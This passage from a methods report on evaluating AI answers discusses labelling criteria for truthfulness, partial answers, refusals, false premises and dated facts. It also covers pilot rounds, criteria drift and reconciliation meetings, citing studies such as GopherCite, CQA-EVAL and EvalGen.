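Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. Labellers judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported when they saw the quotations and used the usual definitions of those terms. They judged only 22.2% of the same answers both truthful and informative when they saw them without quotations, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

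Almost all of GopherCite's failures were untruthful answers, since 96.9% of its answers were informative but only 22.4% were truthful. When asked "What does drinking Red Bull give you?", it replied "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The labellers accepted both answers as supported by the quotations.

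The guidelines required labellers to reject anything they knew to be false, so labellers who read them strictly should have rejected these answers. The labellers' comments suggest that they realised the claims weren't literally true. The examples used to check labelling quality had not included jokes, metaphors or fiction, so nobody had noticed the problem. More examples in the guidelines might have prevented some of these errors.

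A deeper problem was that requiring a quotation could favour false answers over true ones. Few people have written a web page to say that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a system that answers truthfully has little to quote, while one that answers falsely can quote the slogan. The requirement works well when someone has published an article debunking the myth. GopherCite, for example, correctly said that humans use all of their brain and quoted such an article. Menick and colleagues point out that some true claims, such as the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, are almost impossible to support with a short quotation.

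TruthfulQA's questions are deliberately difficult, so the 37-point gap doesn't apply to ordinary questions. It does show that the percentage of answers that are supported can't be used as a measure of the percentage that are true.

### Whole answers and single sentences

GopherCite's answers were short, but current systems often write several paragraphs, in which one sentence can be false and the next true. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether labellers should judge such answers as a whole or sentence by sentence. They took 100 questions that patients had put to a health app and collected three answers to each, from a doctor, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Six doctors, in two groups of three, judged the 300 answers using both methods, and the researchers alternated which method came first. For the sentence-level judgements, the doctors saw the full answer with one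 sentence highlighted at a time, and judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

The three criteria were correctness (agreement with current medical knowledge), relevance to the patient's question, and whether the answer explained risks. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Randolph's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, as with Krippendorff's alpha. Each criterion has two sentence-level figures, one for ratings of individual sentences and one for those ratings combined into a single verdict per answer.

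| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Explains risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

One patient asked whether Accutane, an acne drug, was like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she became pregnant. In the answer, the doctor wrote that the drug treats severe acne that hasn't responded to other treatments. A labeller can check that statement against medical knowledge without looking at the rest of the answer. Its relevance is harder to judge, because it answers neither part of the question but helps explain what kind of drug Accutane is. Doctors might disagree about whether it is useful background or unrelated.

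The guidelines defined a relevant answer as one that deals with all the patient's concerns, gives the details requested and leaves out unrelated information. A single sentence about Accutane is unlikely to deal with both concerns, and a labeller can't tell from it whether another sentence has already covered the same point. Relevance depends on the whole answer, including what it leaves out, which is why one of the labellers found highlighted sentences "kind of tricky".

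Combining the sentence ratings doesn't solve the problem. Bologna and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, which is strict but sensible. But they counted an answer as relevant if at least one sentence was relevant, so one that explained antibiotics and never mentioned pregnancy could be rated relevant.

The increase in agreement on correctness should be read with caution, because the doctors rated nearly every sentence correct and so had few occasions to disagree. When they judged six of the answers again at the end of the study, they repeated their own correctness verdicts less often for sentences (86.4%) than for whole answers (97.2%), though six answers are too few for a firm conclusion. Judging sentences separately can also miss errors that involve two sentences, such as inconsistent doses.

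The choice of method also changed the results. When labellers judged whole answers, the doctor-written ones scored lowest for correctness, at 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When labellers judged individual sentences, the doctor-written answers scored highest, at 0.99, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. The doctor-written answers were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that labellers mistook length for information and marked them down. If so, answers that were correct but less complete received lower correctness scores, even though the labellers had a separate definition of correctness in front of them.

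When judging whole answers, the doctors agreed least about risks. This criterion is a form of completeness, since labellers have to think of the warnings an answer should contain and notice any that are missing. Bologna and colleagues recommend judging correctness by sentence and relevance by whole answer, and suggest that a checklist might help with risks. Judging by sentence took about 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for whole answers, but judging three sentences instead of six gave similar ratings at about half the cost.

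### Partial answers

A partial answer can lose marks under any of several criteria. TREC labelled it inexact and gave it no marks. The labellers in *ragR* gave half a mark for relevance if an answer addressed only part of the question, left out something important or contained a lot of irrelevant material. *OmniMemBench* (2026), which tests the long-term memory of AI agents, gives half a mark for correctness if an answer has "substantive omissions or partially incorrect details". If a system averages 0.5 on that scale, readers can't tell whether its answers are incomplete or partly false.

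More labels can distinguish these cases. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes, ranked by quality. If the task is to name three European cities, "Paris and Rome" is partial. "Paris, Rome and Madrid", with an accurate note of each city's location, is correct with valid extras and ranks higher. "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Tokyo" is correct with invalid extras and ranks below the partial answer. Under the rule in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, by contrast, most false extras don't count against an answer.

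Yotkova and colleagues accept that some neighbouring classes might switch order in other applications. For a patient who asks for all the drugs that interact with a medicine, a missing drug may be more dangerous than an extra one, while a journalist may prefer two correct facts to three correct facts and an invented one. People and a language model labelled the same 1,638 examples and agreed well on the eight classes, but the questions came from exams and had short answers.

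### Refusals

"I don't know" is a poor response if the answer is easy to find and a good one if there is no answer. The TREC organisers included 46 questions with no known answer in the news collection and gave credit for saying so. They reasoned that in many applications a wrong answer does much more harm than admitting ignorance.

Including unanswerable questions in the total can change which system scores higher. *MARO* (2026), an evaluation on Korean policy reports, has 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions, and reports some results for the 90 and others for all 100. Suppose one system answers 72 of the 90 correctly and makes up answers to the other 10, while a second answers 68 correctly and correctly refuses all 10 unanswerable ones. The first system scores higher on the answerable questions (80% to 76%) but lower overall (72% to 78%).

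Labellers also need a definition of a refusal, because many answers decline and then offer a guess. *MARO* counts an answer as a clean refusal only if it declines without offering a substitute. In practice, a script looks for the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" in an answer shorter than 400 characters. This crude rule matched people's verdicts in 67 of 80 cases, compared with 45 for an automated grader.

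A system can also refuse to answer questions it would probably get wrong. Menick and colleagues had GopherCite say "I don't know" whenever a model trained on labellers' preferences gave its answer a low score. When it attempted 70% of the questions from Natural Questions, the share of its attempted answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to about 90%. Out of 100 questions, that means about 63 good answers, 7 bad ones and 30 refusals, instead of 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad answer does, which a score covering only attempted questions doesn't measure.

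### False premises

If a user asks which two countries the Gotthard road tunnel connects, the best answer has to reject the premise, because both ends are in Switzerland. A labeller who checks only whether the answer names two countries would mark that answer wrong. Under the definitions of Yotkova and colleagues, an answer that contradicts the question's premise belongs in the lowest class. Evaluators who use that scheme for real questions would therefore need reference answers that correct the premise.

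Other schemes have explicit rules for these questions, but the rules differ. *OmniMemBench* gives full marks only if an answer identifies the false premise, so an answer that expresses doubt but still invents a reply does not get them. The German guidelines in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of yes-or-no questions about politics, have three labels: the answer clearly accepts the false premise, clearly rejects it, or leaves the matter unclear. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) also uses three labels, but calculates accuracy from them. An answer is accurate if it agrees with a true claim, disagrees with a false one or stays neutral on a mixed one. An evasive reply to a false claim therefore counts as an error, whereas the German guidelines give it a separate label.

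Before applying any of these rules, someone has to decide whether the premise is false. For *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), researchers labelled the premises of 100 chatbot questions from WildChat as true or false. They had already set aside questions they couldn't judge, for example because they lacked the expertise. A second labeller agreed with the first on 85% of those that remained. The paper also reports that systems that check premises poorly do worse on ordinary questions. An evaluation with only false premises would miss this problem, because a system could do well on it by objecting to everything.

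### Answers that depend on the date

Tom Cruise and Nicole Kidman had divorced by the time of the 2002 TREC evaluation. But the articles in the collection dated from 1996 to 2000, so "Nicole Kidman" was still the correct answer to the question about his wife. The articles supported that answer even though it was out of date, and a system that relied on web reports of the divorce would have lost the point.

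Min and colleagues examined 100 questions and found that time was the source of ambiguity in 13. For "When does the new family guy season come out?", they told workers to rewrite the question for up to three of the most recent events before 1 January 2018. This produced separate questions about seasons 14, 15 and 16, each with a fixed answer. The rewritten questions are easier to label, but they no longer test whether a system can work out which season is new.

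The opposite approach is to accept old answers, as WebGPT's developers did with their ten-year rule. Labellers then don't have to reject an answer just because a system's training data ended too early, but most people who ask a question want the current answer.

Answers can also be hard to compare if they come from different years. GopherCite searched the live web, while the reference answers it was compared with came from a 2018 version of Wikipedia. If a fact had changed in between, both answers could be right for their own date. Guidelines therefore need to specify whether an answer should be true on the date of the question, the source or the labelling.

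## Pilot labelling and the writing of criteria

Guidelines have to cover many decisions, such as whether to accept an outdated answer and how to treat partial answers, refusals and false premises. Nobody thinks of all of them while drafting, so researchers try out a draft on a small sample before the main labelling and rewrite the parts that cause problems.

### A pilot round

A typical pilot has these steps:

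1. Draft the guidelines, with a definition of each criterion and a few examples.
2. Draw a small random sample of answers that covers every system and type of question in the evaluation.
3. Have at least two people label the sample without consulting each other.
4. List every answer on which their labels differ.
5. Sort the differences into slips, unclear rules and real differences of view.
6. Rewrite the rules that caused trouble.
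7. Repeat with fresh answers until a round turns up few new problems.
8. Freeze the text, and relabel any answer that will count towards the result but that someone judged under an earlier version.

The sorting in step 5 shows what to do next. Suppose two people label 50 answers for whether they address the question, and differ on 12. In three cases, one of them misread the answer, so the labellers need to take more care. In seven, the answer covers only half of a two-part question, and one extra sentence in the guidelines would settle how to label it. In the other two, both labellers understood the rule, but one thinks that "see a doctor" addresses a question about symptoms and the other doesn't. Clearer wording won't resolve those two, so someone has to choose a view, perhaps in a reconciliation meeting, or accept that the labels will differ.

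The repeat round needs fresh answers, because agreement on the original 50 might only show that the labellers remembered their discussion.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe such a pilot in *Exploring the Problems, their Causes and Solutions of AI Pair Programming*. They were sorting online posts about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, rather than judging AI answers, but the procedure is the same. Two of the researchers decided whether each post contained specific information about using Copilot. They labelled 100 posts from one source, 25 from another and 35 from a third, to check that they applied the criterion in the same way to each source. Chance-corrected agreement, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.81 and 0.83 for all three sources. The two researchers explained each disagreement to a third, and the three settled it together.

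A further trial, on 60 posts, led to new rules for recording problems, causes and solutions. For example, if users had suggested several causes for one problem, the researchers would record only a cause confirmed by the person who reported the problem or by the Copilot team.

A small pilot can miss rare problems. If one answer in 50 raises a particular difficulty, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no example of it (0.98⁵⁰). With 150 answers, the chance falls to 5%. Researchers can add difficult cases on purpose, but the pilot's agreement rate is then a poor predictor of the rate in the main labelling, where more answers will be easy.

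### Criteria drift

People often don't know what they want from an answer until they have read some, so even a longer draft of the criteria would need a pilot. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine people who used language models in their jobs. The participants used a tool called EvalGen to evaluate a model that extracted entities, such as company names, from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants marked outputs good or bad, and the tool used those marks to choose automated checks.

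Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for instance, first rejected any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes kept the hashtag symbol in "#Nike" and sometimes dropped it, and wondered which was acceptable. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

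Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs is also how they work out their criteria.

How a labeller interprets a criterion can change a published figure substantially. Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs contain only proper nouns and another 25 contain mostly proper nouns. The pass rate is 60% if all entities must be proper nouns and 85% if most must be. A labeller who switches from one rule to the other halfway through, without relabelling the earlier outputs, will report about 73%, which is incorrect under either rule.

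Several participants went back and changed their grades. Another instead twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because it seemed bad. Such labels look reliable but no longer record what the labeller thinks.

The study shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is in large projects. It had few participants, who did one short task and worked out their own criteria, whereas most labellers apply criteria that someone else has written. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to teachers updating a marking scheme as they see more students' work, and then regrading.

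### Learning or overfitting

People who change their criteria after seeing AI answers may have learned what matters, or they may have adjusted their standards to suit those answers. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that people wrote before and after seeing AI answers. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had been clients of a dietitian or had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. They read a request, such as one for dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three AI answers and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models did the same exercise.

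Some of the criteria that the dietitians wrote after seeing answers dealt with real faults. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet or carb cycling after an answer had recommended both. Other criteria turned features of the answers into requirements. After reading an answer that opened by calling a food product a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should give this verdict right away. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the text was easy to understand until they had seen answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2 each.

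The number of criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, however, fell from 2.6 per dietitian to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed people's focus. But the later count includes only new and revised criteria, so the dietitians may have seen no need to repeat earlier ones.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether these changes are genuine drift or resemble overfitting, in which a machine learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Their study can't show which. No participant tried a second time to write criteria without seeing answers, so some of the new criteria may have come from having more time to think. The researchers also didn't test the criteria on other answers. A more direct test would be to apply the early and late lists to answers from unfamiliar systems and see which came closer to experts'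 considered verdicts.

They advise experts to write criteria before seeing any output and, if the budget allows, to return later to look for errors and omissions. They note that educators recommend writing a marking scheme before reading students' work. This is compatible with Shankar and colleagues' example of teachers who revise the scheme as they mark, since a teacher can do both. If evaluators list early and late criteria separately, readers can see which ones came from the answers.

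### How people rewrite a criterion

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, recorded the changes people made to their criteria. Fifteen IBM employees with experience of evaluating models wrote criteria for an automated grader. They judged article summaries, invitations to an office party, and answers to staff questions about company policy. Each person did six tasks, scoring single outputs in three and comparing outputs in the other three. They could run the grader, see whether it agreed with them, and revise their criteria until they were satisfied. They ran it 131 times, about one and a half times per task.

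When participants scored single outputs, 37% of their changes made a definition more specific. Another 18% left the wording alone and switched to a different model as the grader. Changes to the wording included these:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition | The email mentions different cultures and holidays, such as Christmas and Diwali | It must also use words like "holiday" and "festive" instead of terms exclusive to one culture |
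| Broader definition | The email is inclusive to all cultures, backgrounds and genders | The email is inclusive to all cultures and backgrounds |
| Exclusion added | The summary is accurate and concise | It must also contain no invented data |
| Fewer options | Absolutely, somewhat, no | Yes, no |
| More options | Yes, no | Excellent, good, average, poor |

Making a criterion more specific does not always make it clearer. The narrower definition in the table requires an email to mention holidays such as Christmas but also to avoid terms exclusive to one culture, so two labellers could still disagree about whether an email may say "Christmas party".

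Participants also interpreted "inclusive" differently. Some wanted the email to name every culture's holidays, while others wanted it to mention no culture. One took the word to mean financial inclusion and set a $40 limit on gifts. An invitation that mentioned Hanukkah and Diwali could pass under one person's criteria and fail under another's, however precisely each person wrote them.

Some participants changed their own verdicts during the process, so agreement with the grader at the end is weak evidence that a criterion is sound. The criterion, the grader and the person's verdict could all have changed to produce that agreement. Ashktorab and colleagues also warn that criteria can become too specific to the examples people have seen, and recommend showing them more varied examples.

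Splitting a broad criterion into several narrower ones works only if labellers can judge each one separately. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people judged AI answers over three rounds and merged the listed criteria into a few overall impressions. They tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Disagreements persisted even after the researchers simplified the task.

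### One view or many

When labellers understand a word like "inclusive" differently, researchers have to decide whether they want one definition or a record of the differences. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view that every labeller must apply, while under descriptive guidelines labellers give their own views.

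To show the difference that instructions make, researchers gave three groups of 20 people different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Percent agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Short question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

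People who received only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same tweets. AI answers are different from tweets, but the result suggests that evaluations that define "helpful" in one line may record labellers' personal opinions, even if the researchers intended a common standard.

Prescriptive guidelines suit organisations that need to apply a specific policy, such as Facebook, whose guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages. Outsiders can read such a policy and object to it. Disagreement between labellers is also easier to interpret, because it means either that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules need revising. But someone has to choose the official view, and may overlook minorities in doing so. Labellers need training, and still have to use their own judgement where the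 rules don't settle a case. Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

Descriptive guidelines can show which items divide people and whether different groups see them differently. But researchers may need dozens or hundreds of labellers per item to represent a population. One study of toxic language had 641 labellers but could cover only 15 examples. Researchers also have difficulty telling a careless label from an unusual opinion, and a majority vote discards the range of opinions they set out to record.

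For AI answers, the choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. Researchers need prescriptive guidelines to judge whether a passage supports a statement, and descriptive ones to find out what users prefer. In a pilot with descriptive guidelines, researchers should correct slips and confusing instructions but leave real differences of opinion alone.

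Examples in guidelines can influence people in unintended ways. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) found that the examples shown to crowd workers often repeated short word patterns, which carried over into the data the workers produced. This is only indirect evidence about labelling, because copying a phrase is different from judging an answer. Still, if every good answer in the guidelines is long and full of citations, labellers may start to reward those features. Varied examples, including short good answers and long bad ones, reduce this risk.

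### Criteria that favour one system

If researchers write their criteria while looking at one system's answers, the criteria may favour that system. Suppose the pilot uses only answers from system A, which tends to open with a direct verdict, and the labellers like this enough to require it as well as correctness. Systems A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but A opens with a verdict 95% of the time and B 70%. If correctness and opening style are unrelated, 76 of A's answers pass and 56 of B's do, so the rule gives A a 20-point lead even though the two systems are equally accurate.

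Readers may well prefer answers that open with a verdict, so the rule isn't necessarily bad, but nobody checked B's answers for good features that A's lacked.

The bias can also work against the system in the pilot. The dietitian's rule about the paleo diet came from an error in an answer, and such rules penalise the mistakes that labellers happened to see. If labellers see only A's mistakes, the criteria may miss the mistakes typical of B. Szymanski and colleagues' participants wrote some criteria that copied good features and others that ruled out faults. The study did not use these criteria to score systems, so it gives no estimate of how large the bias is or which direction is more common. Drawing equal numbers of pilot answers from every system is an easy precaution.

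Favouritism is more likely if developers also use the criteria to improve their system, as WebGPT's developers did. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) raises a related concern about AI systems that propose research ideas. Its researchers collected human ratings in two waves and fitted an automated grader to the first, so the grader reflected what people valued at that time. To check whether a system tuned to this grader had really improved, they had people rate one unchanged idea in both waves. If the new ideas score half a point higher than the old ones, but the unchanged idea has also gained half a point, the corrected scores show no improvement. A single idea is a weak basis for this correction, because its rating could change for reasons that don't apply to the others.

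### Safeguards and what they cost

Hiding the systems' names during the pilot prevents people from writing rules to suit a favourite. This takes little effort, although people can still recognise a system by its style. Hiding the names also makes it harder to notice when one system makes most of the errors of a certain kind, so researchers who want to diagnose faults have to wait until the labelling is over.

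Keeping pilot answers out of the final test means that the score doesn't depend on the answers used to write the rules, but it also makes the test smaller. If 50 of 200 questions go to the pilot, the margin of error for a score near 50% grows from about ±7 to ±8 percentage points. The time spent labelling can be a bigger drawback. At WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison, two pilot rounds of 50 comparisons, each judged by three labellers, would take 50 hours of labelling.

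Researchers can date each version of the guidelines and record which version each label used. Otherwise a score may mix two standards without anyone noticing. When a rule changes, someone has to relabel the earlier answers it affects, which can be hard to find. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they applied to each item, information that most labelling methods lose. Researchers could then find the items that relied on the old rule. This adds work to every label, and it doesn't help when a rule is new, because no earlier label could have mentioned it.

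Labellers can become stricter even when the written criteria stay the same. In the Chatbot Arena data, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month within the same identifier. The identifiers came from network addresses, so some may have covered several people.

Chen and colleagues suggest having labellers judge a fixed set of old answers in each period, so that researchers can measure the change in standards and subtract it. To test the idea, they estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not include the model in question. The correction cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The drawback is that labellers spend part of their time on answers whose quality no longer interests researchers.

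Preregistration means publishing the criteria and the planned analysis before the main labelling begins. It prevents researchers from trying several versions of either and reporting only the one with the best result. If they later discover a bad criterion, they must either keep it or explain the change. Preregistration doesn't ensure that labellers interpret the criteria the same way.

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that had to combine material from other people or agents. In one task, an agent wrote a parliamentary committee's report from witness evidence. It failed on a claim if it cited the claim without either of two limitations that the witness had attached, such as a small sample. The researchers decided in advance that a failure rate of 20% would count as substantial, but whether the agents exceeded it depended on the labeller.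 The automated grader put the rate at 39%. Adjusting this figure to match each of three human labellers in turn gave 14%, 46% and 83%.

### A pilot with smaller questions

Xie and colleagues responded with new guidelines that replaced each broad label with a few factual questions. For the committee reports, labellers now said whether the report restated the witness's finding and whether it kept each limitation. A fixed rule then turned these answers into a label. In a second task, an agent wrote a court ruling after one lawyer had misstated a fact. Labellers said whether the ruling followed the official record or the lawyer, and whether it called the lawyer's statement wrong.

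Two new labellers tried the questions on a small sample. Their answers led to the same label for 6 of 10 rulings and 9 of 12 witness claims, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.42 and 0.50.

For a third task, two labellers with expertise in machine learning checked points in AI-written reviews of research papers. They rated each point as accurate, partly accurate, inaccurate or too general to check, and agreed on only 14 of 32. Most disagreements were about general statements, which one labeller called accurate and the other said contained no specific claim. A rule for how to rate general statements might therefore remove many of the disagreements.

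Although it used only a handful of examples, the pilot also exposed a gap in the guidelines and a faulty item. Labellers had to say whether each review argued for the score it gave, but nobody had defined what this meant for vague reviews, and labellers disagreed about several of them. In the faulty item, the question was about the defendants' convictions, but the court ruling discussed their death sentences.

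The pilot's 10 cases are too few to measure agreement. If 6 of 10 labels match, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 83%. The sample was also deliberately unrepresentative. According to the automated grader, the ruling had repeated the lawyer's error in 3 of the 10 cases, compared with 2.9% of rulings in the full study. The pilot also does not show whether smaller questions work better than broad labels, because the labellers and items both differed from those in the earlier round. Researchers could test this by giving one group the old guidelines and another the new ones, with the same items for both.

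Smaller questions may also lead to a different conclusion than an overall judgement. The reviews came from an experiment in which three vague reviewers outvoted one reviewer who made specific points. One labeller rated 13 of the specific reviewer's 16 points as accurate, against 10 of 16 for one of the vague reviewers, and the other labeller's counts were 11 and 5. But when they judged each side as a whole, the first labeller found the vague majority better grounded on all four papers and the second on three. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the labellers had checked points from only one of the majority's three reviews. Researchers who planned to report which side was better supported would still have to decide, before the main labelling, which judgement they meant.

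## Reconciliation meetings and other ways to settle disagreements

Even after a careful pilot, labellers will disagree on some answers, but most scores need one label per answer. Researchers can discuss the disputed answers in a reconciliation meeting, take a vote, ask a senior person to decide, or keep the different labels. Their choice affects the final score and what a reported agreement figure means.

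### A meeting from start to finish

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, describe their meetings in unusual detail. They labelled published papers that used machine learning, rather than AI answers, and recorded, for example, whether each paper reported who had labelled its data. Every week, five students labelled the same papers in separate spreadsheets. The team leader, a research scientist, compared the spreadsheets and listed the disagreements, and the team met to discuss them. They tried to reach a consensus instead of counting votes, and the leader decided if they couldn't.

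An evaluation of AI answers could use the same procedure. Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg, and can I reheat it in the microwave?", and three labellers judge whether each answer addresses the whole question. At the meeting, they and the leader see the question, the answer, the guidelines and everyone's labels, but not the name of the AI system. For each disputed answer, the leader asks people on both sides to point to the words that led them to choose their label.

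One answer is long and mostly about boiling times. Two labellers say that it doesn't address the microwave, but the third points to a warning near the end that a whole egg can burst if you microwave it. The two had missed that warning, so they change their labels, and the guidelines need no new rule.

Another answer gives boiling times and adds that reheated eggs are a matter of taste. All three labellers read that sentence, but only one thinks it deals with the microwave question. After some argument, the group decides that mentioning a topic isn't enough, and that an answer has to state whether reheating is possible. The group now has a label for this answer and a rule for later ones, but someone also has to check earlier answers against the rule.

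The rule that labellers agree on when settling a disagreement often matters more than the label. In a follow-up study, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) had to decide whether data from medical records counted as human-labelled. They decided that it did if a doctor had diagnosed high blood pressure, but not if a script had picked out readings above a threshold, and they could then apply this rule to any similar paper. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), participants discuss a disputed case to write a guideline for similar cases, not to decide that one.

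### What happened to agreement

After labelling 164 papers and revising their instructions, Geiger and colleagues had at least two team members check every label again. All labellers gave the same initial label on 66.67% of items in the first round and 84.80% in the second.

The smaller number of labellers could explain most of this increase, because two people are more likely to be unanimous than five. If each labeller independently gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 92% of the time, five labellers will all agree on 66% of items and two will agree on 85%. Labellers in the second round also saw a summary of the first-round labels, which could also have raised agreement. The meetings and the new instructions may well have helped, but we can't tell how much from the agreement rates in the two rounds.

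In the 2021 study, at least four people labelled each of 200 papers. They had practised on 40 others, but before reconciliation they were unanimous on only 48.0% of items on average. Geiger and colleagues considered this too low to rely on a majority vote. They found that most disagreements arose because some labellers had missed information that others had spotted, and that those labellers usually changed their labels once they saw it. Disagreements about how to interpret the same text were less common, especially after the first few weeks. Oversights may be rarer with AI answers, which are usually much shorter than research papers.

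In *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) reported a larger change, again on a task that didn't involve AI answers. Two of them sorted programming errors by type, cause and effect. After they had labelled 5% of the posts, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was close to 0. They then held a training session to clarify the categories, and kappa was 0.82 once they had labelled 10%.

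The second sample included the first 5% of posts, which the pair had already seen. Even if they now agreed on all of those, kappa on the new posts must have been roughly 0.64 to give 0.82 overall, so the session probably made a large difference. Kappa was above 0.90 in later checks. The pair continued to meet after about every 10% of the posts and settled their disagreements in front of a supervisor.

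### Why agreement after a discussion is not evidence of reliability

If two labellers agree on 78 of 100 answers and then settle the other 22 through discussion, the 78% shows how consistently two people can apply the criteria independently. The 100% agreement they report afterwards shows only that they finished their discussion. They could have reported the same figure after initially agreeing on only 50 answers, or by tossing a coin for each disputed one.

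The discussion may also greatly affect the score. If labellers initially agreed that 60 of 100 answers passed and 18 failed, the final pass rate could be anywhere from 60% to 82%, depending on what they decided about the other 22. Readers who see a pass rate of 71% with "full agreement" can't tell that other people might have settled many of those 22 cases differently.

To test the criteria, researchers need a second team that took no part in the meetings. The new labellers would receive only the written guidelines, including any rules that came out of the meetings. Everyone on both teams would then label the same new answers alone, and the researchers would compare the labels before any discussion. If the original team agree with one another on 90% of answers but with the newcomers on only 75%, some of their agreement probably depends on shared understandings that nobody wrote down. Hiring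 new labellers because they agree with the researchers, as GopherCite's were, would make the test too easy.

Separate groups of grant reviewers can disagree widely even when the members of each group mostly agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, examined panels that scored applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 within panels but −0.05, no better than chance, between them. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes earlier studies in which discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. In its own data, from a European research programme, reviewers agreed closely even before they met. Judging a research proposal is a much broader task than deciding whether an answer addresses a question, so separate teams of labellers may differ less than grant panels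 do.

Some studies of AI answers measure agreement only after discussion. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three labellers judged whether each of 299 examples showed inappropriate agreement with the user. They labelled the examples separately, then discussed their conflicts and finalised their individual labels. The paper's agreement figures explicitly use the finalised labels. Labellers could keep their original view, so agreement wasn't automatically 100% and the figures are somewhat informative, but they don't show how often the three would have agreed without discussion.

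Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a sounder method in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They tested services that resell access to AI models by comparing their answers to knowledge questions with those from the official models. A program marked the simple answers, and two of the researchers labelled the rest. Their labelling sheets hid which service had supplied an answer and whether it came from an official model. Wu and colleagues calculated agreement before any discussion and stored the final labels separately from the original ones.

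In their last round, both researchers labelled 233 answers and agreed on 228 (97.9%). They used rules from an earlier round to settle the five disagreements and one answer with a missing label. Under one rule, an answer to only part of a multi-part question earned no credit.

The questions had factual answers and a marking key, so labellers could reach high agreement more easily than they would on a criterion such as helpfulness. Wu and colleagues also warn that "shared rubric errors remain possible". Two careful labellers can agree perfectly by applying the same wrong rule. The error can also spread, because the researchers copied another 1,011 labels in that round from identical answers they had already settled.

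### Which disagreements discussion can resolve

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowd workers for an experiment on two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, without a definition of sarcasm. In the other, they used an official definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

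After labelling on their own, workers joined groups in which one person disagreed with two others. Some groups lost a member, leaving two people who disagreed. The groups discussed the case by text chat in two sessions, using pseudonyms. Each worker then privately chose a label or called the case "irresolvable". Schaekermann and colleagues counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

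Groups were less likely to resolve a case if they put their disagreement down to personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were about nine times lower if everyone in the group blamed personal taste than if nobody did. For each of the other two reasons, the odds were about four times lower. However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

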